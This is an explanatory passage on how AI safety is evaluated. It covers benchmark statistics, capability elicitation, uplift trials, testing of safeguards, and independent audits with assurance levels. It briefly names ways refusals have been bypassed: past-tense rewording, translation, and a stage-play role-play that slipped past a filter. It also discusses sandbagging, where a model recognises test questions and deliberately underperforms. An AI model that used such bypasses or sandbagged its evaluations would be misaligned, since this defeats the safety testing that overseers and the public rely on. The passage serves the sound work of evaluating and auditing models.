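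The problem is worse for safety benchmarks. Kaur examined eight that people cite as evidence that a model is safe to release, and they do not all measure the same thing. XSTest checks whether a model refuses any of 250 harmless prompts. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so a model could pick the safe answer every time and still help a user who asked for something dangerous. Even a benchmark of plainly harmful requests may measure only whether a model recognises familiar wording. Attackers have got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it into a less common language or, as with Alder's stage play, presenting it as role-play.

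### What a clean result proves

Suppose a benchmark does measure the right thing. Alder has repaired the chat assistant and tests it on 1,000 new harmful requests, and this time it refuses them all. How low must its failure rate be?

If the true failure rate is p and the requests are independent draws from one pool, the chance of getting no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, this is very close to −ln(0.05)/n, which is 2.996/n, or about 3/n. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper in a medical journal.

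For Alder's 1,000 requests the bound is 0.3 per cent. At that rate, ten million customer requests like those in the test would produce 30,000 failures. The real rate may be much lower, or even zero, but Alder can't rule out 0.3 per cent on this evidence.

A likelihood ratio measures how far the result should change someone's mind. It is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, and multiplying it by someone's earlier odds gives the odds they should hold afterwards. An official might think it equally likely that the assistant never fails and that it fails 1 per cent of the time. A clean result is certain if the assistant never fails, but has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, if it fails 1 per cent of the time. The official should now put the odds at about 23,000 to 1 against the 1 per cent rate.

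If the rival hypothesis is instead a failure rate of one in a million, the probability of a clean result is 0.999999^1000, or 0.999. The official's belief in that rate should barely fall, from 50 per cent to 49.975 per cent. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about ten failures. That number would be negligible for rude remarks but not for workable instructions for making a nerve agent.

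### The evidential ceiling

Kaur turns this reasoning into a general limit, the "evidential ceiling", which is the largest factor by which one test result can shift the odds between a model with an elevated risk and one with an acceptable risk, given a fixed testing budget. Kaur assumes that the trials are approximately independent, the scoring rule stays the same, and the number of prompts has a feasible maximum, set at 100,000 for illustration. In the worked examples, the acceptable failure rate is half the elevated one. Distinguishing a rate from half that rate is harder than distinguishing it from zero, so these figures are more demanding than the official's.

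If the elevated rate is p, the likelihood ratio for a clean result from n prompts is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n, so shifting the odds towards safety by a factor of k takes roughly 2 ln(k)/p prompts. A tenfold shift takes 458 prompts if the elevated rate is 1 per cent, 46,049 if it is one in 10,000, and 460,514 if it is one in 100,000. The last figure exceeds the assumed budget of 100,000 prompts. If the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, that budget can't shift the odds towards safety even twofold.

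A regulator can use the formula to calculate in advance how large a test must be. If it considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, it needs the odds to shift a hundredfold before it approves the release. That requires 915 clean prompts when the elevated rate is one in 100, 9,204 when it is one in 1,000 and 92,097 when it is one in 10,000.

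Kaur writes partly to defend benchmarks against critics who think them almost worthless. Kaur finds that, with 520 prompts and an elevated failure rate of 1 per cent, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence about the failure rate as a single observed failure. A model that failed 1 per cent of the time would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also suggests the lower rate, and a clean result suggests it more strongly. For elevated rates below about one in 750, a single failure is more informative than a clean result. These comparisons concern how often a model fails, and one reproduced failure is still enough to show that it can fail.

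How much the eight benchmarks can establish depends on the rate in question. The table applies the same formulas to the five that Kaur names, treating every prompt as an independent trial. XSTest and SafetyBench don't count harmful answers, so their figures show only what tests of their size could establish.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Upper bound after a clean result | Chance of a clean result if 1 in 100 fail | Chance of a clean result if 1 in 1,000 fail |
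|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

Seven of the eight benchmarks are large enough to keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model with a 1 per cent failure rate below 5 per cent. None is large enough to do the same for a failure rate of one in 1,000, which would take 2,995 prompts. Comparing two models, which is what people most often use these benchmarks for, is even harder when failures are rare. If one model fails 1 per cent of the time and the other 0.5 per cent, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 14.9 to 59.3 per cent across the benchmarks. Testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to raise that chance to 80 per cent.

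These failure rates are assumptions. Kaur did not measure how often any model fails, and nobody knows the true rate for catastrophic harms such as help with biological weapons. If the true rate is very low, no practical number of prompts answered without a failure can establish that it is acceptable.

Real benchmarks also tend to contain less information than their size suggests, because designers often write a few templates and vary the wording. If Alder's 1,000 requests were 40 basic requests, each reworded 25 times, the assistant's answers within each group would probably be similar. If the correlation within groups were a modest 0.1, a standard correction would divide the sample size by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. The test would then be equivalent to about 294 independent requests, and the upper bound would rise from 0.3 per cent to roughly 1 per cent. Kaur treats this correction as a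 rough guide and recommends a fuller statistical model for formal reporting.

Developers do not always publish enough for readers to make such corrections. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts. But it sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were bad. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that led to a bad response, but not the share of responses that were bad, which is closer to what users would experience.

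### When test prompts differ from real use

The 3/n bound applies to the pool from which the test prompts came. To extend it to customers, Alder has to assume that their requests resemble the test, and a larger test provides no evidence for that assumption. If the assistant fails only on requests written as stage plays and the benchmark contains none, Alder could run a million prompts without a failure, but the bound would not apply to a customer who writes in that form.

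Kaur tested the assumption by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots. On a measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real questions. The lower score is unsurprising, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. For serious misuse, it matters most how closely the benchmarks resemble what real attackers type. The comparison doesn't show this, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks.

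A benchmark of harmful requests is a cautious test if its prompts are at least as likely to cause a failure as anything customers send. Ordinary requests are milder, but an attacker who has seen the public benchmark can choose a prompt that isn't on it and may be more likely to cause a failure.

Red-teaming departs further from the assumptions, because its prompts are neither a sample of real use nor independent of each other. Kaur would count 100 messages sent by an expert in one line of attack as one trial, so entering n = 100 into the formula would greatly overstate the evidence. A second trial requires starting again with a different attacker who knows nothing of the first attempt.

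A few such campaigns can still provide strong evidence. If a campaign would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time, a campaign that fails to break the model multiplies the odds that it is acceptable by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to match that if the elevated failure rate were one in 1,000. These percentages are invented, so a real red team would have to estimate its own. Kaur suggests estimating the first by testing the team on a model known to have the dangerous ability. The second is harder to estimate because it requires a model already known to be acceptable.

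### Safety benchmarks as a legal trigger

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", so regulators have to decide which models those are. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) considers whether safety benchmarks could help. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study as outside advice, not as the Commission's position.

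The study distinguishes how capable a model is from how dangerous it is. A model may fall short of the best on general tests and still give effective help with a cyberattack. Vanschoren therefore proposes two triggers for classification: a high score on capability benchmarks, which shows how much a model could do, and a poor result on safety benchmarks, which shows a tendency towards particular harms.

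To limit the cost, testing would have two tiers. Every general-purpose model would take a cheap set of capability tests and some quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a capability threshold, and those meant for sensitive settings such as medical diagnosis, would also take detailed tests for specific dangers, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

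The tiers partly defeat the purpose of having two triggers. A model below the capability threshold that raised no concern about manipulation or loss of control would generally skip the second tier. If it were unusually helpful to cyberattackers, nobody would find out, because the tests for that are in the second tier. The safety trigger was supposed to catch such models. Adding a few quick cyber and weapons questions to the first tier would reduce this problem but take more work.

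Vanschoren writes that cybersecurity benchmarks are fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Many safety benchmarks cover only narrow topics or use questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. Vanschoren calls for common standards, regular updates and continued red-teaming by human experts, since fixed questions miss unforeseen dangers and skilled attackers can work around them.

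Many models fail more than 10 per cent of the time on AILuminate, a benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard and keeps some of its prompts private. A few hundred prompts are enough to establish a failure rate that high, so a poor result is a sound reason to look more closely at a model. Exempting a model from scrutiny because it scored well is much harder to justify, particularly for weapons risks, where the failures that matter may be far too rare for the test to detect.

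Using benchmarks to assign legal duties would also change developers' incentives. Developers usually want high capability scores, and the concern is that contamination has inflated them. If a high score brought extra obligations, some developers might prefer their models to do badly. Vanschoren therefore asks for safeguards against both deliberate underperformance and gaming.

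## Capability elicitation as a search for the most a model can do

In capability elicitation, testers work to raise a model's score on a dangerous ability, because a determined attacker wouldn't give up after one refusal. Without that effort, a developer that would prefer a low score can get one without cheating, by having its testers ask each question once, give the model no tools and count every refusal as a failure.

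### From a threat to a decision

Developers start from a threat scenario, which describes who might cause harm, how, and what the model would contribute. They turn the scenario into a danger threshold, choose a test that can show whether a model has reached it, and commit in advance to a response. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives a worked example in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer.

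In METR's cyber scenario, a model carries out damaging attacks by itself, for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. Testing this directly would mean attacking someone, so METR uses a measurable threshold instead. A model reaches the threshold if, after elicitation, it can solve with 50 per cent reliability hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

The developer must be able to protect the weights from most thieves before it develops such a model, so it has to forecast when a model will reach the threshold. It also runs quick tests during development, for instance whenever the effective computing power behind the model doubles. Before release, it runs a full assessment and must check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities.

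Each step can go wrong separately. A model might solve practice challenges but fail against a company whose security staff are watching the network, so the test would overstate the threat. The response can also be too weak, and METR warns that the measures in its template may not be enough for the dangers they address.

Alder's policy requires more safeguards if Heron could "substantially help" a novice develop a biological weapon, but that threshold is vague. Unless Alder defines "substantially" before testing starts, it will be interpreting its policy and its results at the same time, with a launch date approaching.

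### Ways to raise a model's performance

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared what eight developers had published about their elicitation methods. It used the standard in the EU's code of practice, which calls for "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation. Three of the eight had published details, and they used many of the same techniques.

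The easiest technique is to improve the prompt. Testers read the failed answers, work out what went wrong and rewrite the instructions, as Anthropic reported doing in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tools can make a bigger difference. A model that writes a program without running it will miss mistakes that running it would reveal, so testers may provide a code editor and a terminal, the window in which programmers type commands. They also write scaffolding, software that organises a long task, for example by summarising earlier steps when the record becomes too long for the model to read at once.

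Testers can also give the model more computing time to reason before answering or to work on a task. Google DeepMind described two time budgets for tests of machine-learning research, one with 43 runs of 45 minutes and the other with 16 runs of two hours. Both total about 32 hours, but a model that needs 90 minutes to solve a problem can succeed only under the second.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself through a short round of extra training on examples of the task. It can bring out knowledge that the model has but rarely uses. With enough examples, it also teaches the model new things, so testers have to consider whether the attacker in their scenario could do the same training.

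Developers can use similar training to produce a version of a model that doesn't refuse requests, often called "helpful-only". Anthropic reported using such versions in its weapons tests, and OpenAI reported using them where relevant. Without a helpful-only version, testers may not be able to tell whether a model failed because it lacked the knowledge or because it refused to use it.

Finally, testers can let the model try again. If it solves a task in 10 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. The table applies the formula 1 − 0.9^n, where n is the number of attempts, to the numbers that developers reported.

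| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Who reported this many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | |
| 5 | 41% | Anthropic, for long virology questions |
| 10 | 65% | Google DeepMind, for hacking (fewest) |
| 12 | 72% | OpenAI, for hacking |
| 50 | 99.5% | Google DeepMind, for hacking (most) |

A single-attempt average over many tasks does not determine the average after ten attempts. Suppose Heron always solves 10 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 90. Its average is 10 per cent on a single attempt and still 10 per cent after ten. The figure of 65 per cent is the most that ten independent attempts can produce from a single-attempt average of 10 per cent. Testers have to make the attempts to learn the actual figure.

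Extra attempts help an attacker only if he can tell which one worked. A hacker knows almost at once whether a program has broken into a server, but a novice given ten laboratory procedures, only one of them correct, may be unable to tell which it is. Counting a task as solved after one success in ten attempts therefore makes sense for hacking but may overstate the danger in biology. A threshold should specify how many attempts it allows. On METR's cyber threshold, a model that succeeds in 10 per cent of single attempts is far below 50 per cent, but it may be above 50 per cent if testers count the best of ten.

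The Future of Life Institute recorded "Not Mentioned" for the other five developers, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. These companies may have done more than they disclosed, but a low score gives outsiders little reassurance if they don't know how hard anyone tried to raise it. Even OpenAI, which listed its techniques, didn't specify which ones it used in which tests. The comparison may not reflect what the companies do now, because it covers models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer ones have since replaced.

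### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The difference came from the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines as the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory between requests and how its context is handled.

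The two setups grew out of a dispute in July 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 per cent in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI ran the model again with two settings switched on, one that kept the reasoning between moves and one that summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The score tripled, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). If 15 per cent on such a test had been a danger threshold, the model would have crossed it only with the two settings on.

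ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, replied that it used standard settings to keep comparisons fair. By September it was publishing both kinds of score. The table shows both for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
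| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score on the standard setup but made almost no difference on the adapted one. A tester who used the standard setup and varied only the effort would have seen scores level off in the low sixties and might have concluded that this was the model's limit. The best adapted run scored higher and cost less, at about 19,000 dollars compared with about 26,000 for the best standard run.

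The standard score is the one to use when choosing between models, because every model plays under the same minimal conditions. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on that setup with 81.2 per cent, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3. The 100 per cent score shows how well Astra can play with the memory features OpenAI built for it. Evaluators testing a model against a danger threshold need this second kind of score, because an attacker could switch on the same features.

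Even a score of 100 per cent doesn't show the most GPT-6 Astra can do, since the model may be able to solve harder puzzles than the benchmark contains. ARC Prize also points out that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, which the real world often lacks. In a third setup, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built small software tools for each game. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, so it doesn't consider them comparable with the results of the people it tested, who had no such help. The combined performance is the relevant measure for a danger threshold, because attackers can also let a model write and run code.

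### When a model fails the test

The adapted setup proved that GPT-6 Astra could do better than 62.7 per cent. No result on the standard setup could have ruled this out, because a failure shows only that these testers didn't bring out the ability with these methods.

Some of this uncertainty comes from chance, as it does when a benchmark finds no failures. Alder can reduce that part by making more attempts, but more attempts won't show what the model could do with a tool that its testers never thought of trying.

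Weak effort can therefore lead testers to underestimate what a model can do, even when it isn't deliberate. Some testers run out of time, and others know biology but have little experience building scaffolding. As with a red team, Alder can check its testers on a model with a known ability, here one hidden behind refusals or a poor setup.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and perform worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Test questions are often easy to recognise because they lack the background a customer would give and concern subjects few customers raise. A model will tend to sandbag if its training rewarded weak answers to questions that look like safety tests, even if it has nothing like a wish to deceive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists sandbagging among the things users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to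 worry about. The remark is the overall impression of a commentator who reviews new models, not a measurement.

Repeated attempts don't solve this problem. The arithmetic above assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, but if Heron underperforms whenever it detects a test, 1,000 attempts may all fail for the same reason. Testers can instead disguise the questions as ordinary customer requests or look for inconsistent results.

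Suppose Heron answers 90 per cent of hard general chemistry questions correctly, but only 20 per cent of easier questions about toxins. Heron may lack the knowledge, perhaps because Alder removed texts about toxins from the training data, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. To find out, the testers could fine-tune Heron on a few dozen toxin questions with correct answers, then test it on different ones. If the score jumps to 85 per cent, Heron probably had most of the knowledge already, since so few examples are unlikely to have taught it. If the score barely moves, Heron more likely lacks the knowledge, although fine-tuning can also fail to bring out knowledge that a model has.

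### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic uses two danger thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known kinds of weapons and the higher CB-2 for novel ones. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes a model at CB-2 as one that would let a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as having reached CB-1. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

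The higher threshold, CB-2, is harder to test because no one can write an answer key for a weapon that hasn't been invented. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's assessment of that model depended on labour-intensive exercises. The reviewers knew of no automated test for CB-2 more recent than May 2026.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from one such exercise with Mythos 5.2. Expert teams used the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders marked their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report from this or any earlier exercise had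 scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

Weak judgement was also a factor in an earlier decision. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's assessments, the older Claude Mythos Preview favoured over-complicated plans and could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert.

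The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's conclusion, but they may understate what the model can do. The teams also reported significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the product and its tools rather than the model's abilities. Better software might have produced better reports, as it produced better scores on ARC-AGI-3.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the higher threshold. He objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed its decision, and he isn't convinced that its method will catch a sudden jump in ability before it matters. He thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by overall impression, and that this usually works.

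His objection also applies to slow progress. If each model is only a little better than the last, and Anthropic has set no figure in advance, no single release may appear to cross the threshold. METR's cyber threshold avoids this by naming a figure. But a model could pass a numerical test of speed while producing plans that no expert thinks would work. Anthropic could state in advance which combination of results would count as crossing the threshold, such as a feasibility score above some level from several teams, and still leave room for judgement.

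Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic about one threshold but disagrees about another, for autonomy, although both have similar evidence. He cites METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

### A trial with novices

The figure of 15 working days was the graders' estimate of what would have happened without the model. An uplift study can replace such estimates with a comparison group. Organizations use the term "uplift" differently, so its meaning needs checking wherever it appears. Researchers at the RAND Corporation apply it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* shows, while the British AI Security Institute focuses on help for people who intend harm. OpenAI has rarely used the word, and has meant an improvement from one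 version of a model to the next, which need not involve people.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended four-hour sessions five days a week for eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand.

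The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily arise by chance.

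This null result is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without language models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the novices' chances to about a quarter or raising them to about two and a half times what they were.

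Other results suggest some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent (P = 0.025). The group with language models did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the results, and estimated that access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

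*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, and neither result for the cell-growing task meets it. Modest help is the most likely reading, but the trial didn't establish it. If Alder had run the same trial with Heron and defined "substantially help" as doubling a novice's chance of success, it could not have ruled out that Heron was over the threshold.

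The novices had a low success rate even though the models already outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and named the wrong materials. Two in five participants with access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Those who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells in a way that text can't. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overestimate how much models help untrained novices, and that their own trial may underestimate what more practised novices could achieve.

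Such a trial measures what a particular group of people got from a model, which may be much less than an expert elicitation team could get. Both figures matter to Alder. Its policy concerns novices, but novices get better at using models, and someone may build a product that does the difficult prompting for them.

The trial has other limits. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. Participants gained access to two new models in August, partway through the trial, so the help available to them changed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, was one of the funders and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, although Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over the design. The models are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results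 to estimate the worst that leading models could do, and the trial is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 would help novices as little.

### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

Hong and colleagues gave participants models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. If the filters had been on, a low success rate might have shown only that they worked. Testing what a model can do is separate from testing what its safeguards let through, and a good result on one test can't replace a missing result on the other.

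Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is available to all users. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations that do beneficial research in those fields can apply for it. The expert teams in Anthropic's biology exercise used Mythos, which was the right choice for testing against a danger threshold.

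Safeguards can even change which model answers a question. With an earlier version, Fable 5, the system switched to a less capable model when it flagged a biology question as risky. This often happened with harmless questions, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut the number of switches by about 85 per cent. A tester who ran a biology benchmark through Fable 5 before and after the update might have seen the score rise even though the underlying model was no more capable, because the weaker model would have answered more of the questions before the update.

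To test the safeguards, Alder should leave them in place and attack the chat assistant as a customer would, through red-teaming or a benchmark of harmful requests. The result applies only while the safeguards remain in place. A thief who copies Heron's weights can remove the safeguards, so Alder must base its security decisions on what Heron can do without them. METR's template accordingly makes protecting the weights a separate duty from checking customers. It also gives outside evaluators access to versions with minimal safeguards.

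Alder needs both results to decide what to do about the stage-play prompt that got past its filter. If Heron's best poisoning methods, after thorough elicitation, contain errors that would make them useless, Alder can repair the filter in the ordinary way. If a toxicologist confirms that the methods would work, Alder should delay the launch until its red team can no longer get them out of the assistant.

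## Independent audits as a check against stated criteria

The red-teamers, benchmark staff and capability testers all work for Alder. A hospital considering the chat assistant can read their results in the system card, but it can't confirm that the tests took place as described or that the testers used the version of Heron now on sale. An auditor can check both, using records that Alder would not publish.

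### What financial auditors do

Investors have long had the same problem with company accounts. Managers write the accounts and outsiders can't go through the bank records, so an independent accountant checks the records for them. Brundage and colleagues compare a system card to a company's financial statements. They compare a developer's safety and security measures to internal controls, the routines a company uses to catch mistakes and theft, such as requiring a second signature on large payments.

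An accountant needs criteria before she starts, because accounts can be judged right or wrong only against a set of accounting rules. A bill on local-government accounts in the Illinois General Assembly defines a "compliance examination" in these terms. The accountant must obtain "reasonable assurance" that the subject matter, measured against the criteria, is free from material misstatement, and then give an opinion in a written report. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to affect a reader's decision. Reasonable assurance means high confidence but not certainty. Accountants can also give limited assurance, which takes less work and usually means stating that they noticed nothing wrong.

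A financial auditor might pick 60 payments and trace each to an invoice and a bank record, instead of accepting a manager's word that all the payments are genuine. If the company withholds records, she can qualify her opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similarly unfavourable conclusions when a developer refuses access without a good reason. They also want lead auditors to sign their findings, and cite finance research which found that a signature requirement improved results.

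Past failures shaped many of the rules on independence. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about 25 million dollars for auditing and 27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking work it had helped to design, for a client whose fees it depended on. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Aviation had a similar failure with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. The American regulator had let Boeing certify 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts, and in internal surveys 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

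AI auditors will find it difficult to be independent because there are so few leading developers. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An AI audit firm with five equal clients would get 20 per cent from each.

An auditor who does careless work may be sued or lose her licence. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI audit firms are small compared with the harm a model could do, so they might sensibly turn down the riskiest models, where an outside check matters most. The firms might also fear a lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, narrow enough that someone always remains liable for the harm.

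### When an element is missing

Suppose Alder invites Birch, a testing company, to spend two weeks attacking Heron. Birch's skilled staff find several faults, which Alder repairs. This work is useful, but Alder would be wrong to call it an audit.

Without agreed criteria, Birch can describe how Heron behaved but can't conclude that the behaviour was acceptable. Birch also has to trust Alder's claim that the model it received is the one Alder will sell. If Birch reports only that it "found no serious problems", without stating a level of assurance, readers can't tell how thoroughly Birch looked. If Birch signs no overall conclusion, Alder can quote the one favourable sentence and leave out the rest.

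Alder pays Birch's fee and decides whether to invite it back. Brundage and colleagues say that paying the same fee whatever the result is not enough, because a tester may still expect to lose future work if its report is harsh. Doing the job badly could damage Birch's reputation, but Birch may owe no duty to the hospital that relied on its report.

### What the auditor can see

Brundage and colleagues divide access into four kinds. With black-box access, an auditor sends messages to the model and reads its answers, much as a customer would. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model reached an answer, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it gave to different words. White-box access includes the model's weights and all its internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model: training data, source code, test logs, versions without safeguards,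 and the company's own documents.

Most outside evaluators have only black-box access. As of January 2026, they had rarely if ever received training data or even basic documentation of how a developer trained and deployed its model. In the most open pilots, evaluators saw some of the model's reasoning, tested versions that did not refuse requests, and interviewed one member of staff. Outside evaluators can't always be sure which model they are testing, because some providers switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are busy.

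Developers have good reason to be careful about giving auditors access, because a leak of the model's weights would itself be a disaster. Other industries have ways to share secrets safely. When one company considers buying another, for example, a small team may study confidential records in a closed environment and stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tested software that lets each side keep its material hidden from the other, but so far only on small systems that no customer uses.

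Limited access can make an accurate finding misleading. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part correctly and readers draw a conclusion about the whole. Four versions of the error could occur at Alder:

- The auditor examines the chat assistant, while Alder's engineers use an internal version of Heron with far wider permissions.
- She examines the assistant in May, and in June Alder relaxes the filter.
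- She confirms that Heron refuses a harmful request in a chat, but the coding agent breaks the same request into harmless-looking steps and completes them all.
- She finds that the public service is secure, while the weights sit on a poorly protected research server. At least two leading developers have already had research secrets stolen.

More testing of the chat assistant would not prevent any of these errors. The auditor needs to know what else Alder runs, who can change it and where Alder keeps it, so she needs records and interviews as well as a model to test.

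### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a conclusion warrants. Auditors at higher levels take less on trust.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions and settings; a few internal documents | In three weeks, no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skilled elicitation to find; staff who don't follow the written policy |
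| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's workings; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | The developer's capability tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights, training data, and any system or decision she asks about | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
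| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | The developer kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Alder tested the March version of Heron but kept training the model until May. This case shows how the first two levels differ. At AAL-1, an auditor would mostly accept Alder's statement that it had tested the model it was about to release. At AAL-2, she would sample the test logs and check that the tested model matched the one on sale, so she would have a good chance of noticing that Alder had tested an earlier version.

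AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached when the proposal appeared, and some other fields would not consider such work an audit. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with current technology.

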